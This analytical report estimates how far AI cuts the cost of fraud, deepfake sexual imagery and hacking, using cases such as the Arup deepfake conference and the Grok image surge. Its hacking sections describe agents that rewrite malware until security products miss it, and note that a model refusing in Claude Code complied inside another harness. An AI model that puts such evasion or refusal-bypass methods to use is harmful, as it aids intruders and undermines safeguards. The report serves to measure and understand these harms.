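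AI can also make the content of an advertisement more expensive. *Deep sham* (Chen and Hu, 2024) describes one clip that imitated Hong Kong's chief executive, John Lee, promising viewers that an investment of HK$2,000 would become about HK$60,000 within a week. Before AI, a scammer could have put an invented quote beside Lee's photograph for almost nothing. Suppose the scammer now pays $50 for a clip and $5,000 to show it. The clip adds 1 percent to the cost, so it pays for itself if it brings in just over 1 percent more money than the photograph would have.

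There is little evidence that such clips do this. According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, police learned of 21 deepfake clips of officials or celebrities in seven months but had received no report of anyone losing money as a direct result. Some victims may have lost money weeks later on a fake trading site and never mentioned the advertisement. Still, the number of clips is a poor measure of the harm they do.

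### A stranger's face at the bank

Banks and lenders that accept customers online often ask for a photo of an identity document and then check the applicant's face. A criminal with a forged or stolen document therefore still has to pass the face check. Face-swapping software, which puts one person's face over another's in a video, can help with that.

Hong Kong's first detected case was not very lucrative. Between September 2022 and July 2023, a gang used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans. RTTNews' *Hong Kong-based multinational company loses $25 mln in deepfake scam* reports that the gang had eight identity cards, made 90 loan applications and 54 attempts to register bank accounts, and fooled facial recognition at least 20 times. The sum involved was HK$200,000, or about $26,000. Split equally among the nine people arrested, that would be less than $3,000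 each for up to eleven months' work. Because the gang had only eight identities to use, a cheaper face swap would hardly have helped it.

Face swaps are probably worth more to criminals who need accounts to launder money from larger frauds. Šlerka describes a Hong Kong network, broken up in 2025, that opened fraudulent accounts with deepfakes and stolen documents. The network as a whole caused $193 million in losses, but that figure does not show how much the face swaps contributed. If software can open accounts in strangers' names, it could ease the shortage of money mules that has limited other frauds.

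Synthetic images and video have not yet replaced money mules. Ma's *Hong Kong police arrest 71 over stooge accounts* describes a two-week operation in which police held 71 people on suspicion of laundering money through their accounts. They included students, homemakers, construction workers and security guards. Scammers evidently still find it worthwhile to use real people who can pass an identity check with their own faces.

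### Video calls in romance fraud

A live face swap lets a scammer appear on a video call as the person in the profile photos. The Record reports that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime identified more than ten vendors selling deepfake software to criminal groups in Southeast Asia.

A Hong Kong syndicate that police raided in 2024 is the clearest example of what such software can and cannot replace. Its members used face swaps to appear as attractive women and took HK$360 million ($46 million) from men across Asia, according to The Star's *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men* (2024). The syndicate still had to recruit university graduates to build fake trading platforms, and some of them were among the 27 people police arrested. It also trained its recruits and gave them a manual on creating personas and approaching victims, according to Protos' *Hong Kong busts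 crypto scam that used AI deepfakes*. It worked from a 4,000-square-foot industrial unit, where officers seized more than 100 phones.

Even if each of the 27 had used a separate $10,000 face-swapping tool, the tools would have cost $270,000, only 0.6 percent of the syndicate's takings. Most of its work went into people, premises and trading sites. With the software, someone still had to sit in front of the camera and talk.

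The software lets any trained recruit do that job. Without it, a scammer needs a performer who resembles the photos and is available whenever the victim calls. Group-IB found scam operations advertising for "AI video actors", which suggests that there is still demand for performers. The dating studio described earlier also kept real people for its video calls, although it had automated most of its messages.

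### The Arup fraud

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering company Arup received a message from someone posing as the company's chief financial officer in Britain and asking for help with a secret transaction, according to Chen and Hu's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* in the South China Morning Post. The employee had doubts but joined a video conference in which everyone else was fake, and became less suspicious after seeing what looked like the officer and several colleagues.

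The fraudsters put a lot of work into seeming genuine. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* reports that they contacted Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video conference, and told other employees to attend the meeting too. They made the fake executives from video and audio publicly available on YouTube, police said, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

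The video was less sophisticated than many accounts suggest. Hong Kong police believe the fraudsters recorded everything in advance, although Group-IB uses Arup as an example of a live deepfake. The employee could not converse with anyone. The false officer gave instructions and ended the meeting on a pretext, and the fraudsters sent further payment orders by instant message. Within about a week, the employee had made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. Police received a report on 29 January and were still investigating in June.

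Arup's systems stayed secure throughout the fraud. In the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, calls it "technology-enhanced social engineering". Greig later spent about 45 minutes making a live deepfake of himself with open-source software, but the result was not very convincing. A recorded clip is easier in one respect, because its maker can discard bad attempts before anyone sees them.

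Nobody outside the gang knows what it spent, but an invented budget shows how the video might compare with other expenses. Suppose five people prepared for two months at $5,000 a month each, bought five bank accounts at $1,000 each and paid $50 for each of six clips. The total is $55,300, and the video accounts for about 0.5 percent of it. A gang with those costs would break even if one attempt in 460 brought in as much as the Arup fraud did. If launderers kept half the money, it would need one in 230.

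Suppose the clips had required a film studio and cost $100,000. The gang would have needed one success in 165 attempts, which could still be a good bet. The price of video was therefore probably not the only obstacle to this fraud. A gang would also have had to find a studio willing to fake a company's executives and stay quiet afterwards, and generative tools remove the need for that accomplice.

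The more realistic baseline is the same fraud by email and telephone. Criminals have long impersonated executives that way, and Šlerka cites a British energy company that lost €220,000 in 2019 after a phone call from a supposed chief executive. Video adds almost nothing to the cost of such a fraud, so uplift per dollar depends on how much more often it persuades someone to pay, or how much more they send. The Arup employee's fading doubts suggest that the video helped, but one success is not enough to measure how much, because failed attempts rarely become public.

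### Repeats and rarity

Other gangs have used much the same method to steal smaller sums. In May 2024, an employee of another multinational in Hong Kong sent nearly HK$4 million (about $510,000) after an almost 30-minute video conference with a fake chief financial officer. Police think the fraudsters altered public footage and played it during the meeting.

A case in Singapore shows how much a fraud's profit depends on the final stage, keeping the stolen money. In March 2025, fraudsters contacted a finance director over WhatsApp, introduced a false lawyer and had the director sign a non-disclosure agreement. They then held a Zoom call with deepfakes of the chief executive and others. The director transferred more than $499,000, but became suspicious when the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million. Police traced and withheld the full amount within two days of the transfer, according to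 the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025). The gang therefore probably made a loss, even though the impersonation had worked.

These frauds remain rare in the official figures. The Hong Kong government counted three deepfake fraud cases in 2024, compared with 9,204 telephone deceptions that cost HK$2.91 billion. Ma's *Scam cases up by 11.7% in Hong Kong* reports that police recorded 44,480 scams of all kinds that year, so known deepfake cases were fewer than one in 14,000. The count may miss victims who never realised they were watching a fake. But even a rare method can do serious damage. Arup's loss alone equalled about 7 percent of the year's losses to telephone deception.

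The preparation required may explain why these frauds are rare and involve large sums. Someone has to work out who can authorise a payment, find footage of the right executives and line up accounts that can receive millions. That much work isn't worthwhile for stealing $500, even if the video is free.

### When the picture is the harm

A person who makes a fake sexual image of someone they know can cause harm without persuading anyone to pay or finding a money mule to move the proceeds. The image humiliates its subject, and may do so even if viewers do not believe it is real.

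Money, time and effort still limit this abuse, because each potential abuser will put in only so much. Two hours of skilled photo editing would cost $30 at the wage assumed earlier. Far more people might do it if it took only one photo and one typed sentence. Reducing the money, time and effort required therefore adds new abusers and lets existing ones target more people.

"Nudify" services, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude, have brought the cost close to that level. Some charged $9.99 a month in 2023, according to Fortune (2023). A subscriber who made ten images would have paid about a dollar each, a thirtieth of the editor's price. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that the services spread to schools that same year. Until then, makers of fake sexual videos had mostly targeted prominent women, because making the videos took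 technical skill and extensive footage. With nudify services, a single photo was enough to target anyone.

Ten leading nudify sites drew more than 10 million visits in October 2025, only 4 percent more than six months earlier. Visits to Clothoff, one of the best-known services, reached 1.98 million, more than double their monthly average in the first half of the year, but some of that growth may have come from its rivals. The small overall rise suggests that once the price is this low, further cuts attract few new users.

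Revenue is harder to establish. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes services that sell credits under names such as "gems" and pay commission to people who bring in customers. One service claims its commission scheme has generated $2.6 million in profits for affiliates, a figure Graphika could not verify. As a rough illustration, if one visit in 100 led to a $10 purchase, the ten sites would take in about $1 million a month.

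The image may be a minor expense for the operator of a nudify tool, even though it is almost the only expense for the customer. Operators also have to attract visitors and get paid. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools on Meta's platforms in 2025. Taking payments can be awkward too. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) reports that Clothoff disguised its sales as downloads of gaming content.

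### Grok in January 2026

The largest known burst of such images came from a mainstream service. Users of the social network X could ask Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter a photo, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days after his post, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

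Estimates of how many were sexual vary with the method. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images through two AI models, checked a selection by hand and conservatively estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 images and estimated just over three million sexual images of men, women and children. Its definition included people in underwear or swimwear, so an adult's request for a bikini picture of themselves would count. Neither total is limited to non-consensual images.

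The same sample contained 101 sexualised images of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the basis for the estimate as the 4.6 million images that Grok made during the period. Scaling the sample up to that total gives about 23,000 sexualised images of children. Allowing only for sampling error, the likely range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

This surge depended on images being cheap to make, but publicity set it off. Making the images was free both before and after Musk's post, yet output rose 14-fold. The publicity spread on a network where people could see and copy each other's requests. On 8 January X restricted image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. The drop is consistent with even a modest price deterring many people, though paying also ties a request to a payment method, and the public outcry may have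 put some users off.

Uplift per dollar can't be calculated for someone who pays nothing, so time is the better measure. If typing a request took ten seconds, two hours of editing took about 700 times as long. At $15 an hour, that is about four cents' worth of time compared with $30. Grok also posted the picture for users, often where its subject could see it, so they did not have to find an audience. MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok posted more than 40 times as many sexualised images in just over a week, though an image and a video are not equivalent.

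X tightened the rules again in mid-January, saying that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored bikini requests, but that Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual content in private. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) had opened an investigation on 12 January and continued it after X's changes. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the European Commission's inquiry was still undecided in early December, when an EU ban on nudification tools took effect. Vergnolle adds that X had not mentioned Grok as a possible risk in any of its three annual risk reports to the EU.

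### Children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to have it removed, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high as in 2025. Girls appeared in 98 percent of the images for which the charity recorded age and gender.

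The charity's count includes only images that its analysts found and identified, so changes in where they look can affect the trend. These images are also a small part of the total. The estimate for Grok over 11 days is nearly four times the charity's count for six months, although the Grok estimate covers sexualised images of children, some of which may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

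Children's reports describe a harm that image counts miss. Hundreds of British under-18s who reported nude or sexual images of themselves said someone had faked or manipulated the images, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*. The Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers* reports a survey by Thorn, a child-protection organisation, in which 6 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had been targets of deepfake nudes. The same page cites a UNICEF estimate of up to 1.2 million child victims of sexual deepfakes in 11 countries.

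Surveys miss children who never learn that a picture of them exists, and they may wrongly count children who blame AI for an image that someone edited by hand. Even so, a figure near 6 percent is far too high to come from a few skilled forgers.

### What video adds to a still image

| | Still image | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Price | About 3 cents, or free | $5–$50 for a made-to-order clip |
| Time | Seconds | Minutes for a generated clip |
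| Skill | One photo and a typed request | Little for a recorded clip; a trained performer for a live call |

The cheapest made-to-order video clip costs more than 160 times as much as a still image, though this overstates the gap because the clip's price includes the seller's labour. The skill gap is closing faster than the price gap. Lyu (2025) argues in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* that consumer tools have brought the technical barrier for video almost to zero, and that fakes are already good enough to fool most people on a low-resolution video call.

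A fraudster gains from video mainly when the victim or a bank expects to see someone move or speak. A still photo would not have worked in Arup's video meeting, or in an identity check that asks the person to turn their head. For a fake receipt or profile photo, video costs more than a still image and adds little.

Fake sexual stills have probably had more victims than videos because they take less source material and effort to make. A video may hurt each victim more, since it appears to record an event and, with a cloned voice, can make the victim seem to take part willingly. That may persuade strangers, such as a future employer, who would dismiss a single picture. But a girl whose whole class has received a fake nude picture of her has already suffered much of the harm that a video would cause.

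## How far do AI agents cut the cost of hacking?

Hacking a company takes several kinds of work. An intruder looks for exposed computers and accounts, finds a weakness and gets in. They then explore the network, gain wider access, copy or lock valuable data, and turn it into money or intelligence. Any malicious software has to evade the victim's security products throughout.

Some of what hackers need was always easy to get, since anyone could run a free scanner or buy a stolen password. According to Anthropic, working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and people skilled enough to use them were scarce. An intruder in an unfamiliar network has to work out what each machine does and where to go next, and no off-the-shelf tool did that well. The tools were also expensive.

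### Why it helps to join the stages

A tool that makes one stage of an intrusion cheaper still needs a person to read its output and start the next stage, whereas an agent can continue by itself. The table below shows the difference for a hypothetical $10,000 intrusion, made up of five stages of skilled labour at $1,800 each and $1,000 for servers and accounts. In this example, the agent does each stage for a tenth of the price, and a skilled person always succeeds.

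| Method | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Cost per success | Uplift per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled person does everything | $10,000 | 100% | $10,000 | 1 |
| AI makes one stage free | $8,200 | 100% | $8,200 | 1.2 |
| Agent does all five, 90% reliable at each | $1,900 | 59% | $3,200 | 3.1 |
| Agent does all five, 70% reliable at each | $1,900 | 17% | $11,300 | 0.9 |

The agent saves far more than the free tool does, but only if it is reliable, because one failed stage ruins the attempt. If it has a 70 percent chance of completing each stage, it costs more per success than the person it replaced. The table slightly overstates the agent's cost, since an attempt that fails early costs less than a complete one. A person who steps in when the agent gets stuck can also rescue many attempts, which may be why most of the attackers described below kept someone involved.

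### Agents against professional testers

In a penetration test, a company pays professionals to try to break into its network and report the weaknesses they find. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) puts the average price at $10,000 to $20,000, which gives a rough baseline for the cost of skilled intrusion work.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents test the security of a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their agent, ARTEMIS, used a supervising model to assign work to other agents. One version ran on GPT-5 and cost $18.21 an hour, while another used a mixture of models and cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 they give for a professional.

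The table covers the first ten hours. The score rewards findings that are serious or technically difficult.

| Tester | Cost | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $182 | 6 | $30 | 53 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | $590 | 9 | $66 | 95 |
| Average professional | $600 | 6.9 | $87 | 61 |

The GPT-5 version has an uplift per dollar of about 2.9, measured by either valid findings or points. The more expensive version outscored nine of the ten professionals, but its uplift per dollar is only 1.3 by findings and 1.6 by points.

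These figures exclude the time needed to check the agents' work. Five of the 11 findings from the GPT-5 version were wrong. If someone paid $60 an hour spent 30 minutes checking each finding, the cost per valid finding would rise to $85, and nearly all of the saving would disappear. A criminal may need to check less, because an attack based on a false finding just fails, although each failed attack gives defenders a chance to notice the attacker.

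The experiment hardly tested whether the agents could avoid notice, because the university's staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. But the models date from 2025, and today's are stronger and cost less for the same performance. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server that none of the professionals could enter, but both missed a serious weakness that eight of the ten professionals found through a graphical control panel.

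A narrower experiment, *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), started its agent inside a test network, so the agent didn't have to break in. Taking over an account cost $17.47 on average, about the cost of 20 minutes of a salaried tester's time. *Shell or Nothing* warns that current benchmarks overestimate how well agents do on real targets, and a test that begins after the break-in is likely to do the same.

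### What the failed runs cost

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency by fixed rules. A thief who finds a flaw in one may be able to take the money directly, so researchers can measure in dollars both what an attack costs and how much it steals. They test the attacks on a simulated copy of the blockchain, so nobody loses money.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic's fellowship programme, first tested ten models on 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models produced working exploits for 207 of them, worth $550.1 million in simulated theft. A thief doesn't start with a list of contracts known to be vulnerable, so in October 2025 the researchers ran agents on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws.

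Running GPT-5 once on each contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per run. Two runs found exploitable flaws, together worth $3,694. Including the 2,847 failed runs, each exploit cost an average of $1,738 and made an average profit of $109.

With a margin that thin, profit depends heavily on the price of a run. If the same runs cost one-thirteenth as much, as they would after a year at the rate of decline Epoch AI estimates, the cost per exploit would drop to $134 and the profit would rise to about $1,700. Xiao and colleagues also expected costs to fall because attackers could filter out unpromising contracts and newer models needed fewer tokens. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70 percent.

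But cheaper runs would not let everyone earn that profit, because only one person can take the money. As more people run such agents, each person is likely to find less. A well-meaning hacker rescued the funds exposed by one of the flaws, and a real thief took about $1,000 through the other four days after the agent had found it.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher returns. A coding agent running GPT-5.5 made $57.4 million in simulated profit from 200 past cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case. It made about $120,000 per dollar spent, compared with $1.06 for Xiao and colleagues' GPT-5 agent. But Huang and colleagues told the agent where each contract's flaw was and what kind it was, so it didn't have to find the flaw itself. The contracts also held much more money than the new ones did. And because the original thefts are public, the models may have learned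 about some of them in training.

Their results are more useful for estimating the cost of one stage, writing an exploit. A language model rated nearly half of the benchmark's cases as medium difficulty, meaning that a person would need between 30 minutes and two hours, or $30 to $120 at a professional tester's rate. These human times are rough because they depend on the model's ratings. In these cases GPT-5.5 captured about half of the original thief's profit on average, so capturing all of it would cost the equivalent of $4.70. Uplift per dollar for this stage is therefore roughly 6 to 25.

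An attacker would not need the best model either. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, made $44.7 million on the same cases at a cost of 37 cents per case. That is 78 percent of GPT-5.5's profit for 15 percent of the cost.

Xiao and colleagues think smart contracts give a lower bound on the economic impact of AI hacking in general. That may be right for the models' skill, but it is doubtful for profits, because someone who steals a company's customer records still has to find a buyer or frighten the company into paying.

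### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic's September 2026 report on real attacks describes uplift by speed, scale and depth instead of cost. Speed is how quickly an attacker works, scale is how many targets the attacker can handle, and depth is roughly how far the attacker gets into each victim's systems and data. In terms of uplift per dollar, speed mainly lowers the labour cost per victim, while scale and depth mainly raise the harm a given team can do.

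| Attacker | Speed | Scale | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Agents rebuild detected tools automatically | More than 20 organisations targeted | Whole mailboxes and a drone maker's development kit |
| GTG-50014, data theft and extortion | Control of one victim's cloud systems in about three hours | Login tokens from more than 40 companies in 34 hours | Data from about 200 customers of one supplier |
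| GTG-50029, lone political hacker | A month-long campaign | 42 targets, at least 14 of them entered | About 140,000 records including political opinions |

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for a group whose activity fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. It spied mainly on Ukrainian and European governments and on makers of military drones. Spies have usually had to replace a tool once security companies learned to recognise it, which took skilled work each time. GTG-20006 used AI agents to watch for detection of its malware, then change and retest it until nothing flagged it. Other agents registered web domains, set up servers and sent phishing emails. People chose the targets, directed parts of the break-ins and refined the agents' instructions.

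Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the cost of this contest back to defenders, "at least in theory". In practice, defenders may still detect malware that passes an attacker's lab tests from what it does on a victim's network.

The operators in GTG-50014 were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Ordinary software can do most of that work, so the volume was not all due to AI. Agents probably made more difference after a break-in, when they worked out how an unfamiliar company's systems fitted together and wrote scripts to extract its data.

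Agents did nearly all the work in the 34-hour theft of login tokens. The theft averaged about 51 minutes for each of 40 companies, but these were not separate break-ins because the tokens came from one store. Anthropic reports no ransom payments for these affiliates, so uplift per dollar cannot be calculated. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies while also extorting them.

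The lone hacker in the table failed to break into as many as 28 of the 42 targets. At the baseline, those failures would have taken up most of a skilled person's time. In this campaign, an agent did much of the work, and the hacker used stolen AI keys, so someone else paid for the computing.

### What threshold did Google see in November?

Google has described an even faster operation. A criminal who had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to build a team of agents. The agents scanned for weaknesses, fixed their own errors and collected thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). CyberInsider reports that this time covered building the system as well as launching it. The six hours don't appear to include the original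 break-in or any later use of the credentials.

When Google published that case in September, it said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets. On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group said agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold", and an accompanying statement read, "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

The Hill's *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* (2026) reports that Google's threshold for this era is what it calls Stage 5, in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. That threshold is lower than the slogan suggests, but it means that AI is now joining stages together, as described earlier, in real intrusions.

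*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes the cases behind the announcement. On an exposed server, Google found data stolen from victims and a system called exploit_agent, which analysed software updates to identify the flaws they fixed, then built attacks on computers that had not installed them. Attackers used another system, CAIRN, in intrusions targeting organisations that included some in the American aerospace sector, and a third tool scanned organisations across Asia. Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had successfully attacked, but it reported that some AI-written exploits failed and that the tools often left recognisable traces.

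A system like exploit_agent can do more harm even if it saves no money, because a faster attacker can reach more computers before their owners install an update. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable computers install the update each week. An attacker who needs three weeks to write an exploit finds about 12 percent of them still open, while one who needs a day finds about 91 percent, roughly seven times as many. If both exploits cost the same and each open computer is worth the same to the attacker, uplift per dollar is about 7.

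Defenders have started to plan for this speed. In late October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave advice on "machine-speed intrusions". Earlier in the year, the US cybersecurity agency CISA cut federal agencies' deadline for fixing the most dangerous flaws to three days.

### Faster attacks or new ones?

The security company Sophos doubts that AI has changed hacking as much as such announcements imply. Its *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on incidents among its 625,000 customers, concludes that AI is speeding up attacks rather than creating new types. Intruders still have to get in, move around and take data out through channels that defenders can watch.

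Its main case is much like GTG-20006. In May 2026, Sophos found an attacker using about a dozen agents inside a customer's network to write malware and test it against three security products. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and did weeks of work in days. The agents' notes described almost complete success at evading the products, but Sophos found the evidence did not fully support this. The same operator later deployed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

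Google's experts estimated that tools make up 36 percent of an attack's cost. If "weeks into days" means tools become seven times cheaper, the earlier cost-share formula gives a 31 percent fall in total cost and an uplift per dollar of about 1.4. An attacker who automates only this stage gains much less than one whose agents also carry out the intrusion.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, likewise said AI made attackers more productive in 2025, especially in early work such as research and malware development. Sophos also found that criminals disagreed about AI. Some forum users were recruiting AI specialists or selling access to models, while others dismissed the technology or worried that it would take their work.

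A possible counterexample came in May 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google helped get the flaw fixed and may have stopped them. The exploit was a familiar type of attack that bypassed a second login check, and the criminals still needed a valid password.

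Anthropic's report agrees with Sophos more than its striking cases suggest. It says that none of the operations relied on a wholly new technique, but that their economics had changed. This makes the sceptical reading less reassuring about cost than it sounds. If a familiar attack costs a third as much, that is still a large uplift, and it makes victims worth attacking who were not worth the trouble before. The sceptics have a better case when they dispute that defenders' existing methods are obsolete or that full autonomy is common.

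The frequency of AI-assisted attacks is harder to measure. Sophos could study its case only because the attacker left the development system on a machine Sophos could examine. In most incidents AI leaves no clear trace, so Sophos thinks the true share of AI-assisted attacks is higher than any company can prove. That is plausible, but if so, a rise in known cases could partly reflect better detection.

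### What agents do not make cheap

Getting access to strong models still takes effort, despite the trade in stolen accounts described earlier. One financially motivated group, GTG-50020, tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all failed. Anthropic found no one using its Fable or Mythos models for hacking in the period it studied.

But refusals by one product may not stop a determined attacker. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the coding tool Claude Code refused to take part, but the same underlying model did not refuse when used through ARTEMIS. Attackers can also get around refusals by using open-weight models.

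Servers and domains still cost money, though agents now do much of the work of setting them up. Making money from a break-in has changed less. Anthropic says people still choose targets, review results and handle monetisation, and that the potential payoff from an attack is largely unchanged. But AI has begun to help with extortion. In one ransomware case, Sophos strongly suspects the criminals used AI to write an analysis of the stolen data, which they then used to pressure the victim to pay.

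Laundering can cost more than an agent saves on hacking, because launderers take a share of the stolen money. Suppose the invented $10,000 intrusion steals $20,000 and a launderer keeps half. The full cost is $20,000. The agent that is 90 percent reliable at each stage cuts the cost of hacking to $3,200, but the launderer still takes $10,000, so the total is $13,200. Including laundering lowers uplift per dollar from 3.1 to 1.5.

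The risk of arrest doesn't fall when computing gets cheaper either. If each successful intrusion carries a one in 1,000 chance of prison, and the attacker would pay $500,000 to avoid prison, the risk adds $500 to the cost of every intrusion. That is 5 percent of the $10,000 an intrusion costs when a skilled person does it, but 16 percent of the $3,200 it costs with an agent. Attacking more victims also attracts more investigators, and agents don't prevent careless mistakes. One GTG-50014 operator exposed the address of a server used in the attacks.

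An intelligence service avoids most of these costs. It wants the stolen documents themselves, so it has no money to launder, and its own government is unlikely to arrest its hackers. The same AI agent may therefore give spies a larger uplift per dollar than it gives thieves.

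## Which capability cuts costs most on a common scale?

The earlier cost-share formula multiplies a stage's share of total cost by the fall in that stage's cost, so we can compare very different operations on one scale. The table applies it to five kinds of operation, assuming that each does as much harm as before. A "measured" figure was observed in a test, an "inferred" figure was calculated from observations and assumptions, and an "assumed" figure is a guess made for lack of data.

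| Operation | Stage AI cheapens | Share of total cost | Fall in stage's cost | Fall in total cost | Uplift per dollar | Remaining bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual imagery | Making the picture (image) | 95% (assumed) | 97% (inferred) | 92% | 12 | Hardly any |
| Intrusion | Skilled labour (agent) | 90% (assumed) | 65% (measured) | 59% | 2.4 | Turning access into money |
| Mass fraud | Conversation (text) | 60% (assumed) | 90% (inferred) | 54% | 2.2 | Accounts and money mules |
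| Influence | Writing (text) | 50% (inferred) | 81% (inferred) | 41% | 1.7 | Reaching an audience |
| Targeted fraud | Research and messages (text) | 20% (assumed) | 96% (inferred) | 19% | 1.2 | Performers, and accounts that can take millions |

The figures in the last three columns are inferred, and the others come from cases described earlier. A fake nude that would have taken $30 of editing costs about $1 from a nudify service. In the university-network test, a valid finding cost $87 from a professional and $30 from an agent. The dating studio's messages would have cost about $98,000 from writers paid $5 an hour and $9,400 from a frontier model. The influence row treats all of the Internet Research Agency's cash payments as writers' wages. In targeted fraud, AI replaces 34 minutes of research and writing with one minute of work and about four cents of computing.

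The table has no row for voice or video because they rarely account for most of an operation's cost. Replacing a caller paid $5 an hour with automated calls would cut the cost of conversation by 58 percent, from 24 cents to 10 cents a call. If conversation is 60 percent of a phone scam's cost, uplift per dollar is about 1.5, less than for text chat. Fake video was under 1 percent of the invented budget for the Arup fraud, so free video would save almost nothing.

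### Does the order survive different assumptions?

The cost shares are the least reliable figures in the table because four of the five are guesses. The next table recalculates each row with less and more favourable assumptions.

| Operation | Low uplift | Assumption | High uplift | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual imagery | 1.9 | The picture is only half the effort | About 700 | The picture is the whole effort and the tool is free |
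| Intrusion | 1.0 | A professional checks everything the agent finds | 5.3 | Agents cut labour costs by 90% and fail no more often |
| Mass fraud | 1.2 | Captives do the talking, and a frontier model replaces them | 7.6 | Paid staff are 87% of the cost, and a cheap model replaces them |
| Influence | 1.2 | Writing is 20% of the budget | 2.0 | Nobody checks the posts |
| Targeted fraud | 1.05 | Research and messages are 5% of the cost | 1.9 | They are 50% of the cost |

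Sexual imagery still ranks first under most assumptions. It would fall below intrusion's original 2.4 only if making the picture took less than about 61 percent of the total effort. That is unlikely for someone who sends a fake to classmates, but it may well be true of someone who runs a website of such images and has to attract visitors.

Intrusion and mass fraud are effectively tied. The gap between them would disappear if conversation made up 65 percent of mass fraud's cost instead of the assumed 60 percent, and nobody has measured that share. If the share were below 45 percent, as it may be in a compound that uses forced labour, mass fraud would drop below influence operations. Targeted fraud stays last unless research and messages make up more than about 42 percent of its cost.

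A change in harm could reorder the table more easily than any of these. If better research made a targeted fraud twice as likely to succeed, its uplift per dollar would double to 2.5, moving it from last place to second. The figures therefore support a claim about images and a looser claim that, in organised crime, agents and automated conversation probably save more than voice or video.

### Modelling the number of attacks

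The table compares an operation with itself, so it can't show how many more people will attempt one once it becomes cheaper. Murray and colleagues built the most developed models that try to include this. They cover nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to a leading state's spies stealing designs from a weapons maker. Each model calculates expected yearly damage as

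number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The team first estimated these factors for a world without useful AI, mostly using incident data from the previous two or three years. It calculated the chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each necessary step, because it assumed that an attack fails if any of those steps fails. It then estimated the factors again for attackers with AI by asking experts what an attacker could do with a model able to solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

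Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for plausibility. A simulation then drew repeatedly from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of possible damage.

The models also give a separate figure for the change in the number of attacks:

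volume uplift = (attempts per attacker with AI × attackers with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker without AI × attackers without AI)

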